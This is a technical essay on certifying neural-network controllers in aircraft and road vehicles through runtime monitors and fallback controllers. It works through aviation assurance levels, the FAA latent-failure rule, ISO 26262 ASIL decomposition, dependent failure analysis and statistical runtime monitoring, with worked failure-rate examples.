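Aviation developers grade their work by development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for functions whose failure would not affect safety. A level describes how thoroughly a team looks for mistakes. It isn't a failure rate, so developing a monitor to level A does not establish a miss probability of 10⁻⁹ or any other value.

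Among the guidelines that the FAA recognises are ARP4754 for aircraft and systems, and DO-178 for software. ARP4754A, the edition that F3269 cites, lets designers assign a lower level to one of two functions if a catastrophe would require errors in both. (ARP4754B replaced it in 2023.) To get the full benefit, the designers must show two kinds of independence:

- Functional independence means that the functions are different enough that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to affect both.
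- Item development independence means that the hardware and software carrying out the functions are different enough that one development mistake is unlikely to appear in both.

A network that follows a route and a monitor that checks the distance to the ground can reasonably be called functionally independent. But if both use the same terrain-processing software, they lack item development independence, because a bug in that software could cause errors in both.

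With both kinds of independence, designers may develop one function to level A and the other to the level that its own worst effect requires, but no lower than C. Alternatively, they may develop both to level B. For a neural controller, the sensible choice is to develop the monitor and the fallback controller to level A and aim for level C for the network.

DO-178C, the current edition of the software standard, has a similar provision for safety monitors. A piece of software's level normally depends on the worst thing it could do, but with a suitable monitor it can depend on the effect of losing the software's function. For example, an autopilot that could dive into the ground may be only a nuisance if it disconnects at altitude instead. For the lower level, developers must build the monitor to the level of the worst failure it guards against, and show that it detects the relevant faults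 under all necessary conditions and that the failure causing the danger cannot also disable it.

These provisions fit F3269 well for the monitor but less well for the network. Level C still calls for written requirements and evidence that the software meets them, which is much of the reason networks are hard to certify. F3269 lets the network have no level at all, so a designer who follows that standard on an aircraft where the network could contribute to a catastrophe may still fall short of ARP4754A. Some evidence about the network would help. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude from earlier work on autopilots for small airplanes that the unassured function doesn't have to be a complete black box, and that its developers can get partial credit for whatever assurance they have done.

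### When the monitor has failed and nobody knows

A monitor can break down months before anyone needs it, and if nobody detects the failure when it happens, it is called a latent failure. US rules used to allow an airplane on which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a disaster. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed this by adding paragraph (b)(5) to section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations.

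The paragraph applies to every catastrophic failure condition that results from two failures, if either could stay latent for more than one flight. The applicant must show three things:

1. Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
2. Once any one latent failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", which the FAA's guidance puts at about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
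3. The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The rule doesn't mention neural controllers, so applying it to them takes some interpretation, but a monitor failure followed by a dangerous command from the network seems to be the kind of combination it describes. Once the monitor has failed, every demand causes an accident. The second condition therefore limits the demand rate λ to about 10⁻⁵ per hour, however well the monitor performs when it works.

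| Certificate for six minutes | Demands per hour (λ) | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10,000 times too high |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 100 times too high |
| 0.99996 | 0.0004 | 40 times too high |
| 0.999999 | 0.00001 | at the limit |

This is a serious problem for the idea that a good monitor can make up for a weak network. The failure budget allowed the network to fail often as long as the monitor rarely did. Under (b)(5), the network's failure rate can't exceed 10⁻⁵, however reliable the monitor is. That is also the lowest failure rate that process-industry rules allow anyone to claim for an ordinary controller, and the figure Rushby suggested for the main software in a monitored aircraft system.

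The third condition limits how long a broken monitor may go unnoticed. Suppose the monitor and the fallback controller each fail silently once in 100,000 hours. The probability of each latent failure is roughly its hourly rate multiplied by the time between checks. The two probabilities add up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ times the number of hours between checks, so technicians must check both parts at least every 50 hours to keep the total within 1 in 1,000.

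A system can meet both numerical limits and still miss the ordinary target for a catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per hour, which also applies. If a monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken just before its check, its average chance of being broken between checks is about half that. With 10⁻⁵ demands per hour, demands that occur while the monitor is broken would alone cause about 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, five times the target. Checking the monitor ten times as often would bring the rate below the target.

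A silently broken fallback controller is worse, because needless switches become dangerous as well. If the monitor hands over control by mistake once every hundred hours, as in the worked budget, the rate is a thousand times the limit even with a perfect network. If the handover happens during normal flying, with nothing else failed, the broken fallback controller could cause a catastrophe by itself, and the same section of the regulations prohibits catastrophes from a single failure. The obvious precaution is to signal the monitor when the fallback controller is unavailable, and F3269 recommends that the fallback controller report this.

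### Can designers avoid the latent-failure limit?

The best way to avoid the limit is to keep the failure from being latent. For example, the monitor could send the switch a signal many times a second, and the switch could select the fallback controller whenever the signal stops. If the monitor failed, the system would then switch needlessly instead of missing a switch it needed. F3269 requires designers to detect and handle failures of the assured parts, and the FAA requires applicants to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical.

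Another way is to test the monitor before every flight. Any breakdown that the test can find would then last no longer than one flight, so (b)(5) would no longer apply to it, but the ordinary target still would. To meet that target with the network certified at 0.99, on six-minute flights, the monitor could break down silently at most once in five million hours. If a network with the same demand rate flew for five hours at a time, the limit would be about once in 200 million hours, because a breakdown just after takeoff would leave the network unsupervised for much longer.

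Neither method detects design faults. A monitor that cannot recognise a certain kind of obstacle will still pass its test every morning and send its signal on time. Development assurance deals with such faults, so the rule's figure of 1 in 1,000 is best read as a limit on silent breakdowns, and an applicant can't use it as a limit on m.

Applicants are exempt from minimising a latent failure if the system would meet the normal safety targets even with that failure already present. The exemption would cover a broken monitor only if the network met those targets by itself, so it is little help to a design that relies on the monitor to meet them.

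The rule covers transport category airplanes, which include airliners, and took effect on 26 September 2024 for manufacturers seeking approval of new designs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had added a similar paragraph, CS 25.1309(b)(5), to its specifications for large airplanes in January 2020. The European version uses "redundancy" instead of "fault tolerance" and "evident" failures instead of "active" ones, but the FAA doesn't expect the differences to burden applicants. Neither version applies to drones, small airplanes or cars, so most of the aircraft for which ASTM wrote F3269 are outside the rule.

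### Should regulators accept F3269 as evidence?

ASTM expected the first edition of F3269 to become an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show regulators that a drone complied with their rules. The second edition is more limited in scope. It offers an architecture from which designers derive their own requirements, which they write into their specification and then verify by accepted engineering methods.

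The main argument for accepting it is practical. When ASTM developed the second edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. A common standard gives applicants and regulators the same list of parts and questions, and makes it harder to overlook a difficult question, such as what happens if the fallback controller isn't ready. Runtime assurance may also make some aircraft safer. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that it could bring small airplanes safety equipment that regulators would otherwise never allow, because certifying that equipment is so difficult and expensive.

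The argument against is that an applicant can satisfy F3269 with almost any failure rate. Two companies could both build the five parts, compute their coverage, measure their delays and verify their specifications, yet one company's monitor might miss one demand in 100 and the other's one in a million. The standard's requirements would not distinguish them unless the safety assessment had already set a figure. The standard also leaves out the integration of hardware and software, where a fault in a shared processor or power supply could disable both the monitor and the network.

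Compliance with F3269 is good evidence that a design has the right parts and that its designers have considered how those parts interact, but very weak evidence for any particular value of m or b. A regulator could reasonably accept compliance as evidence for the architecture and still ask for separate evidence for every number in the budget.

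## How does ASIL decomposition divide a safety requirement in road vehicles?

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets engineers split one strict safety requirement between two independent elements and develop at least one of them less strictly. This is called ASIL decomposition, and engineers can use it to move assurance work from an unassured controller to the part that checks it. Ordinary quality management can be enough for the weaker element if the other one is developed to the full grade. ARP4754A has a similar provision for aircraft, but it keeps the weaker function at level C or above.

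### How a requirement gets its grade

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) is a grade from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A comes QM, short for quality management, which means that a company's normal quality process is enough. Analysts list the hazards that a malfunction could cause in each driving situation and rate each one on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
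- Exposure describes how often the car is in the situation, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (more than about a tenth of operating time).
- Controllability describes how well the driver or others could avoid the harm, from C0 (easily) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten people would manage it).

A table in Part 3 of the standard converts the ratings into a grade. If none of the ratings is zero, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A steering motor that suddenly turns the wheels on a motorway would rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. The same malfunction while parking at walking speed might rate S1, E4 and C1, which gives QM. In a driverless car nobody is ready to take the wheel, so a hazard that rates C1 with an attentive driver may rate C3, which raises the grade by two steps.

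For each hazard, the analysts write a safety goal, such as "the motor must not steer against the driver". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that the goal takes the hazard's grade and that every requirement derived from the goal inherits it. Because the grade belongs to a function, one piece of hardware may serve functions with different grades. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives the example of a car's heating, which is QM when it warms the passengers but not when it clears the windscreen.

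### The permitted splits

Part 9 of ISO 26262 allows these pairs:

| Original grade | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original grade. An element marked B(D) is developed under the rules for B, but the requirement it helps meet was first graded D.

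Several conditions apply. They appear in *Road Vehicles* (2017), the Chinese adoption of the standard's 2011 edition:

- Each of the two new requirements must satisfy the original requirement by itself. Two elements that each do half the job do not qualify.
- The elements must be sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same device or program generally fail this test.
- The element that selects between channels generally gets no reduction. In runtime assurance this is the switch, so for a D requirement it stays at D.
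- If one element performs the function and the other guards it, the guard should get the higher grade, because it is usually smaller and simpler.

If the elements are not sufficiently independent, both keep the original grade. The car maker then still has to develop the neural network to ASIL D, despite having paid for a checker.

### What the split does not relax

Decomposition reduces the effort engineers must spend on avoiding design faults, but it doesn't change the targets for random hardware failure. The Standardization Administration of China's *Road vehicles* (2022), which adopts the 2018 edition, keeps this rule. For a safety goal graded D, the usual target is that random hardware failures violate the goal less than once in 10⁸ hours. That target covers all the hardware involved, including the computer that runs the network. *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, an engineering blog post by sakurai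 (2018), applies the rule to a microcontroller at QM(D), whose hardware still counts towards the D targets even though its software has no safety requirements left.

Integration must also meet the original ASIL. A reader commenting on the blog post cites clause 5.4.12 of Part 9 for this. Engineers may develop the network under QM, but they have to integrate it with its checker and test the pair to ASIL D.

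According to the guideline part of the series, Standardization Administration of China's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a vehicle system needs a functional safety assessment if the highest grade among its safety goals is C or D. Decomposition doesn't change the goal's grade, so a system with a QM(D) network still has to pass this final assessment.

### Why B plus B is not a multiplication

If QM counts as 0 and the grades A to D count as 1 to 4, the two grades in every permitted pair add up to the original. This resembles adding logarithms, but it does not establish that each grade stands for a factor of ten. If it did, two B elements with failure probabilities of 10⁻² would together reach 10⁻⁴, the value for D.

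However, an ASIL has no such value. It specifies which requirements apply in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Salay and Czarnecki count 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to types of test, and the grade determines how strongly the standard recommends each one. For example, software at grade D needs independent parallel redundancy for handling errors, while at grade C the only error-handling mechanism the standard highly recommends is graceful degradation (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). More rigorous development is meant to leave fewer faults, but nobody has to measure how many remain.

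B(D) + B(D) therefore doesn't contain two probabilities that can be multiplied. Even if someone measured the probabilities, multiplying them would require evidence of statistical independence. ISO 26262's usual numerical targets for random hardware failure don't follow the pattern either, since they are 10⁻⁷ per hour for both B and C, and 10⁻⁸ for D.

Companies do treat the grades as sums, though. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in developing the standard, report in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that industry applies the method in some ways that are not fully consistent with its intent. They suggest this may be because car makers have to divide a system into subsystems to write specifications for suppliers, and because designers like to build systems from components that already have an ASIL. A designer might, for instance, buy two sensors developed to B and call the pair D. This reverses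 the method, in which the designer starts with one requirement at D and checks whether each element can satisfy it alone. One of the sensors may have earned its B for an unrelated requirement.

D(D) + QM(D) is easier to defend than B(D) + B(D) because it relies very little on the QM element. But it doesn't show that the system meets the failure budget either. ISO 26262 does not limit how often design faults in the QM element may cause demands on the checker, and a D rating for the checker, like level A in aviation, does not specify the probability that it will miss a demand. If a checker developed to D missed one demand in 1,000 from the network certified at 0.99, the accident rate would be a thousand times the budget in the worked example.

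### A steering network with a torque checker

Suppose a car has a driver and an ordinary steering column, and a neural network keeps it in its lane by sending torque commands to a motor on the column. Suppose also that tests have shown that any driver can hold the wheel against 3 N·m, about the pull of a 1.6 kg weight hung from the rim. The safety requirement, rated ASIL D, is that the motor must never apply more than 3 N·m.

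The engineers split the requirement into D(D) + QM(D). Both halves have the same wording, as in Sakurai's example. The network, at QM(D), must not command more than 3 N·m. A conventional checker, at D(D), must keep the motor from applying more than 3 N·m whatever the network commands. If an unusual shadow makes the network command 40 N·m, the checker cuts off the motor without anyone needing to understand what went wrong inside the network.

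To justify the split, the engineers have to show that the checker can do all of this without the network's help:

1. It enforces the limit against any sequence of commands. If rapid swings between 3 N·m to the left and 3 N·m to the right could make the car unstable, the limit is the wrong one.
2. It measures the torque itself. The network's own report of its command is not enough.
3. It acts before the driver loses the chance to recover.
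4. It cuts the motor through a switch that also meets D.
5. It detects its own breakdowns and disconnects the motor when it can no longer do its job.
6. It leaves the car in a safe state. Here that is easy, because the driver can still steer with the motor off.

The last item is much harder in a car with steer-by-wire, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. If the checker cuts the motor there, the car cannot steer. Where switching an element off could not prevent the violation, a clause in the 2011 edition required designers to show that the independent elements would be adequately available. The 2018 edition dropped that clause and added a chapter to its guideline part on systems that must keep working. A new steer-by-wire standard, which iTeh Standards' *May 2026* (2026) describes, calls for robust redundancy and sets five safety goals graded D or B.

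Engineers must also decompose each requirement separately. The split above covers only excessive torque. A goal such as "the car must not lose its steering" needs its own elements, and a checker that can only switch things off does not help meet it. The car then needs a fallback controller that can steer, developed to ASIL D.

### When no simple checker can recognise a wrong command

The torque checker works because it only has to check that the torque is below 3 N·m, while the driver judges whether the steering is right. Without a driver, the checker would also have to determine whether the steering is right, which is harder.

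Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its network commands a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². This is exactly right on a bend with a radius of 900 m, since 30² / 900 = 1, but it is a serious error on a straight road. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it leaves the lane after √(2 × 0.85 / 1) ≈ 1.3 seconds.

A lower limit would not solve the problem. The limit would have to be 2 × 0.85 / 3² ≈ 0.19 m/s² to keep the car in its lane for three seconds while another system detects the error. At that limit and speed, the car could not follow any bend tighter than about 4.8 km in radius.

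The checker therefore has to locate the lane, and probably the other vehicles. That makes it a perception system, which would have to reach ASIL D. Salay and Czarnecki doubt that perception can meet the standard's assumption that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely. Nobody can write down rules that decide, for every possible image, whether it contains a pedestrian. If engineers can't develop the checker to ASIL D, they can't split the requirement this way, however good the network is.

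Designers can sometimes replace the requirement with a stricter but simpler one, which Salay and Czarnecki call a safety envelope. A planner that must avoid pedestrians could instead avoid all objects. The checker then only has to distinguish objects from empty space, a task they think may be completely specifiable. The drawback is more needless switches, because the car will also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and hard braking on a busy road is a hazard with its own grade. For some functions, the simpler requirement has little drawback. *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) describes a motor whose unwanted activation is dangerous only above a certain speed. Its checker needs a speed sensor and a threshold, and does not have to determine whether the main controller was right.

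### Could the network earn a higher grade?

If the network were rated ASIL B(D), the checker would need to meet only ASIL B. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods would still be usable for such a network, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| Condition | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
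| No specification, but engineers can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A network that steers from camera images usually has neither a full specification nor an interpretable structure, so its position is worse than either row. However, the scores count methods, not the faults each method finds. A team that lost half of the methods might still find most of the faults, but it could not use the standard to show this.

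Salay and Czarnecki propose adapting the software part of the standard, Part 6, instead of exempting networks from it. Developers would write partial specifications (for example, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall) and set requirements for the training data, such as better coverage of high-risk situations. In the earlier paper, Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for the higher grades, so they wanted the standard to require fault tolerance as well. They also recommended that ISO not encourage end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because the standard assumes a stable structure of components that people can inspect one by one.

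For now, QM(D) is the realistic grade for an end-to-end steering network. The ASIL D safety argument therefore depends entirely on the checker and on the claim that the network and the checker are independent.

### Dependent failure analysis

Engineers support the claim of independence with a dependent failure analysis, which covers cascading and common-cause failures. In a cascading failure, a fault in one element causes the other to fail. In a common-cause failure, both elements fail from a single cause. Independence requires protection against both. ISO 26262 also defines a weaker property, freedom from interference, which requires protection only against cascading failures and is not enough for decomposition.

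The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. List the pairs of elements that the split assumes to be independent.
2. For each pair, look for initiators, which are events that could start a dependent failure. They include random hardware faults, mistakes in development or servicing and, since the 2018 edition, ageing and wear.
3. Trace the coupling path by which each initiator could affect both elements.
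4. Decide whether the combination is plausible and whether it would violate the safety requirement.
5. Choose a countermeasure that removes the initiator, blocks the path or makes the failure end in a safe state.
6. Have the analysis verified, and repeat it when the design changes.

For the steering network and its torque checker, some of the entries might be:

| Initiator | Coupling path | Countermeasure |
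|---|---|---|
| The supply voltage drops | One power supply feeds both | A motor switch that opens when power fails |
| The network's software overwrites memory | Both run on one processor | A separate chip for the checker |
| The torque sensor sticks at a low reading | Both read the same sensor | A second sensor of another type for the checker |
| The torque limit in the requirements is too high | Both teams work from one document | Vehicle tests by the checker's team to confirm the limit |
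| A technician loads the wrong calibration | Both use the same file | A separate calibration, compared at every start |

Such an analysis changed Favaro and Piovesan's design. They first tried to split the D requirement for their motor within the software of a single processor, with the critical functions at D(D) and the rest at QM. The two parts would have shared an operating system, firmware, memory and the processor's arithmetic unit, each a possible coupling path. Favaro and Piovesan found too many problems and moved the check to a separate programmable chip with its own clock and power supply and no operating system. The chip cost about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor. Splitting the requirement into B(D) + B(D), with two processors and deliberately different software, would have been too expensive.

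The analysis ends in a judgment of whether the elements are sufficiently independent. It also shows which shared parts the bypass rate κ has to cover, but it gives no probability of joint failure, so an engineer can't get the value of κ from it.

### Errors that occur without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions and explicitly excludes nominal performance. Low sun, for example, could blind both a steering network's camera and the camera of a checker that looks for lane markings. No part would have broken, and both programs would be working as designed. The pair may therefore pass an analysis that starts from faults, even though the two could easily fail together.

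A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It addresses foreseeable misuse and the limits of sensors and algorithms, including learned algorithms. Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose ways to extend dependent failure analysis to these limits, from cameras, radar and lidar through to the algorithms that make decisions. In the steering example, low sun would be an initiator, the cameras used in both elements would be the coupling path, and giving the checker a radar could be the countermeasure.

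The case for this extension is strong when both elements depend on perception, since a shared blind spot is then at least as likely as a shared power failure. However, it is hard to know when the list is complete. A circuit has a limited number of power supplies and clocks, but nobody can list every combination of weather, road and traffic that might confuse two sensors at once. ISO 21448 also has no grades like the ASIL to decompose. It requires developers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and these can be rates. A miss probability for a checker that misjudges scenes therefore fits better under ISO 21448 than under ISO 26262, even though the latter gives the checker its ASIL D. Most of this matters little for the simple torque checker, because low sun doesn't affect a torque sensor.

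### The next edition

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by faults or by the limited performance of an AI element, so it connects the subjects of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The permitted ASIL pairs still come from Part 9 of ISO 26262.

ISO is revising Part 9 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, and the comment period for a second working draft closed on 3 March 2026. Part 8 is further along, with a draft listed for voting from 14 October 2026. The testing company UL Solutions predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the third edition would not appear until 2027. In the Chinese version of the article, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), UL Solutions expects the new edition to make Part 6 more suitable for machine learning, add guidance on training data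 and align with ISO/PAS 8800.

If that gives developers a workable way to bring a network up to ASIL A, they could use C(D) + A(D) and develop the checker to ASIL C instead of D. Unless the new edition also changes the basic rule, the checker would still have to satisfy the whole requirement by itself, so a driverless car would still need a checker that can distinguish a bend from a straight road.

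## What can make the controller, the monitor and the fallback fail together?

A neural controller, its monitor and its fallback controller usually share a computer, a plant model, a set of sensors and a written definition of "safe". A fault in any of these can make two or all three fail at once. Dependent failure analysis helps engineers list such faults, but they still need evidence that each one is absent or rare enough. Some shared faults, such as a dead power supply, count toward the bypass rate κ. Others raise the miss probability m or the fallback failure probability b exactly when the neural controller must be overridden.

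### A shared computer

The safety proof for Simplex assumes that the fallback controller takes effect within a known time. If all three parts run on one computer, faulty neural software can break that assumption without issuing a bad command. It might occupy the processor, fill the memory or crash the operating system, preventing the fallback controller from acting.

*SOTER* (2018) describes a programming framework for robots that depends on this kind of timing. Its monitor runs once every Δ seconds. It computes every state the robot could reach within 2Δ seconds under any commands, and hands control to the fallback controller if any of those states is unsafe. At most Δ seconds pass between two checks, which leaves Δ seconds for the fallback to run. The proof requires the fallback to run in that time.

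The developers tested the framework on a simulated drone that flew between random points for 104 hours, covering about 1,500 km. Fallback controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched control but the fallback controller did not run soon enough. The developers had used ordinary operating-system timers, and they believe that a real-time operating system, which can guarantee deadlines, would prevent such crashes.

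If the 34 crashes are additional to the 109 rescues, the fallback controller failed in 34 of 143 handovers, or 24%. The worked budget limited the fallback failure probability b to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, or about four failures in a million handovers, for a network certified at 0.9999. The developers do not report what was occupying the processor, so the crashes don't prove that the unverified software delayed the fallback controller. But they show that even a correct proof about control is of little use if the computer cannot keep to the schedule the proof assumes.

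A short delay would be enough to make the braking car crash. Its 50 m threshold allows 0.3 seconds between the last check and the brakes taking effect. If a busy processor adds another 0.2 seconds while the network is accelerating the car, the car hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

Shared memory is another risk. In *SOTER*, a global data structure records which controller's commands take effect, and all the monitors update it. If untrusted software could write to the same memory, one stray write might undo a handover.

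*The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) proposes moving the monitor and the fallback controller to dedicated hardware, so that both keep working if the complex controller's processor or operating system fails. Favaro and Piovesan's separate chip for checking a motor follows the same principle.

A hypervisor separates the parts more cheaply. It is a thin layer of software that divides one computer among several operating systems, each with its own memory and share of processor time. The neural network can run under a general-purpose system such as Linux, which has the drivers and libraries it needs, while the monitor and the fallback controller run under a small real-time system. If Linux crashes, the real-time system should keep running. This separation matters when Simplex is applied to deep learning, because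 the software around a deep network is large and hard to verify. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes one such application. But the parts still share the hypervisor, the memory bus, the clock and the power supply. A network that moves a lot of data can slow down the fallback controller's access to memory.

To rule out a shared timing failure, engineers need an upper limit on the fallback controller's response time that holds under the worst load the neural software could create. Tests under normal load would not reveal the problem, but engineers can check the limit by measuring the response time when they deliberately crash the neural software, trap it in an endless loop or saturate the memory.

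Even with separate computers, the controllers usually share actuators. Al-Eryani requires the fallback controller to have more authority over the plant than the neural network has, because otherwise it could not undo what the neural network did. He also simulated a mobile network in which devices created extra, genuine traffic in one cell. The monitor read the true load and switched correctly throughout. The fallback controller kept the mobile network safe with up to 2 additional sessions per period, but not with 5. The evidence needed is a test or calculation of whether the fallback controller can handle the worst disturbance the plant could meet.

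### A shared plant model

Designers often use one plant model for the network's certificate, the monitor's predictions and the recoverable region. *SOTER*, for example, uses the same kind of reachability calculation to determine when the monitor takes control from the unverified controller and when it is safe to return control. If the model is wrong, the network may become more dangerous just as the fallback controller becomes less effective.

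Suppose that the model assumes a dry road, but the road is slippery for 0.1% of driving time. On a dry road, the network causes 0.001 demands per hour. On a slippery one it causes 0.1 per hour, and the fallback controller fails every time because it brakes too late. Slippery roads then cause

0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour,

a thousand times the budget of 10⁻⁷. An engineer who multiplied the average demand rate by the share of time in which the fallback controller fails would predict only about 10⁻⁶. The difference is the covariance term from Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

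Using two models helps only if their errors differ. One team could compute the certificate from equations of motion, while another bases the recoverable region on braking tests at the limits of grip. The best evidence comes from comparing a model with the real plant under the conditions in which the model is most likely to be wrong. Such a comparison can reveal large errors. Jäger and colleagues' robot strayed more than 11 m from its path, although a proof had bounded the deviation at 1 m.

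### Testing a certificate during operation

Designers can also keep testing the model or the certificate while the plant is running. If the plant behaves without randomness, this is fairly easy, because a single step in which the danger score V does not fall disproves the certificate. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that verifies a neural certificate only around the states the system may soon reach, which is much less work than verifying it everywhere. The monitor needs no access to the control network.

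When there are gusts or sensor noise, V only has to fall on average, so one rise proves nothing. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* therefore treats the test as a series of imaginary bets:

1. The monitor starts with one unit of money.
2. Before each step, it bets part of its money that V will fall by less than the certificate requires.
3. After the step, it wins or loses in proportion to the change in V. The terms are such that it cannot make a profit on average if the certificate holds.
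4. If its money ever reaches 20 units, it raises an alarm.

If the certificate holds, the probability that the monitor ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long it runs. As with V, this is because a quantity that does not grow on average seldom climbs from 1 to 20.

One example is a robot that either moves a small step forward or slips back the same distance. Its model predicts a slip on one step in four. The monitor gains three quarters of its stake on each slip and loses a quarter on each forward step. If it always stakes half its money, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the money stays the same on average if the model is right. If a steep hill makes the robot slip on half its steps instead, the money typically grows by almost 10% per step and reaches 20 units after about 32 steps.

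*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses bets to test the plant model instead of the certificate. A probability estimated from data is almost certain to be slightly wrong, so the paper gives each outcome a range of probabilities. A bet must be fair for every probability in the range.

Kurečka and colleagues show that one existing type of monitor can miss a systematic mismatch between a model and reality. In their running example, a robot moves along a line of cells, and its model gives each move a 65–85% chance of success. Wind actually raises the chance to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left, both outside the range. But if the robot moves equally often in each direction, 75% of its moves succeed, which is the middle of the range. A monitor that counted only successes would miss the effect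 of the wind, while one that also recorded direction could detect it. The researchers ran 925 tests in 23 environments and report that their own monitors, which can use such extra information, detected mismatches faster and missed fewer of them.

### What the false-alarm limit leaves out

The 5% limit concerns false alarms only. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly.

Such a monitor misses small problems more often than large ones. In one experiment in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, the researchers weakened a controller's commands by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step. Three versions of the monitor each detected this in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When the commands were weakened by 20%, all three detected it in every run, after a median of roughly 1,300 to 2,300 observations, or about one to two minutes at 20 observations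 a second. The paper also proves an upper limit on detection time for persistent violations, but this limit grows with the inverse square of the violation's size, so a violation half as large may take four times as long to detect.

These methods are therefore much better suited to gradual changes, such as wear or a heavier payload, than to sudden ones. A car that hits a patch of ice may have only a second or two to respond.

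The false-alarm limit also applies to a whole run, whereas the failure budget counts needless switches per hour. If the test restarts on every six-minute flight, a limit of 5% per flight allows up to 0.5 false alarms per hour, fifty times the rate of needless switches in the worked budget. One continuous test over the aircraft's whole life would keep the total probability at 5%, but years of losing bets would leave the monitor with little money when a problem appeared. The method therefore holds some money in reserve for new bets.

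Designers must also decide what to do after an alarm, because if the model is wrong, the recoverable region computed from it may be wrong too. The best response is probably one that depends as little as possible on the model, such as slowing down long before the usual threshold.

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) account for uncertainty in the monitor's model by using simulation runs to learn a range for each probability. Their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges would give. They prove that this estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same sensor readings, provided the real system lies within the ranges. If the simulator leaves out ice, the learned ranges may not cover its effects.

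### Sensors that cannot tell safe from dangerous

If the network and the monitor use the same camera, glare that hides a danger from one will probably hide it from the other. A better-trained monitor can't recover information that the camera never captured. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, turn this into a limit that applies to every possible monitor. (Another theorem of theirs concerns replacing the network.)

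Suppose a car is driving into low sun. In state x the lane is clear, so keeping speed is safe. In state x′ a pale truck blocks the lane, so keeping speed is dangerous. The camera images are almost the same in both states. Three numbers describe the monitor's problem:

- α is the highest probability with which the monitor may accept the dangerous action in x′.
- β is the highest probability with which it may refuse the safe action in x.
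- δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that x and x′ give to any set of possible measurements. If δ is 0, the measurements are equally likely in both states, and if it is 1, they always reveal which state is the true one.

Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof has four steps:

1. In x′, the monitor accepts the action with probability at most α.
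2. The monitor knows only the measurements, plus any random numbers it generates itself. Its probability of accepting the action can therefore differ between x and x′ by at most δ.
3. In x, it therefore accepts the action with probability at most α + δ.
4. By the definition of β, it must accept the action in x with probability at least 1 − β. So 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which is the result.

If δ = 0.1 and α = 0.001, then β ≥ 1 − 0.001 − 0.1 = 0.899, so in this light the monitor must disallow keeping speed at least 89.9% of the time when the road is clear. The table shows how this minimum changes with better sensors.

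| δ | Safe actions that the monitor must refuse, if α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.9% |
| 0.1 | at least 89.9% |
| 0.5 | at least 49.9% |
| 0.9 | at least 9.9% |
| 0.99 | at least 0.9% |

These refusals are needless switches. If the car met the clear but ambiguous scene once an hour, it would make about 0.9 needless switches per hour, compared with 0.01 in the worked budget. It could meet the scene only about once every 90 hours and stay within the budget. With the budget's stricter limit of m = 4 × 10⁻⁵, a monitor that accepts the safe action 99% of the time needs a δ of about 0.99.

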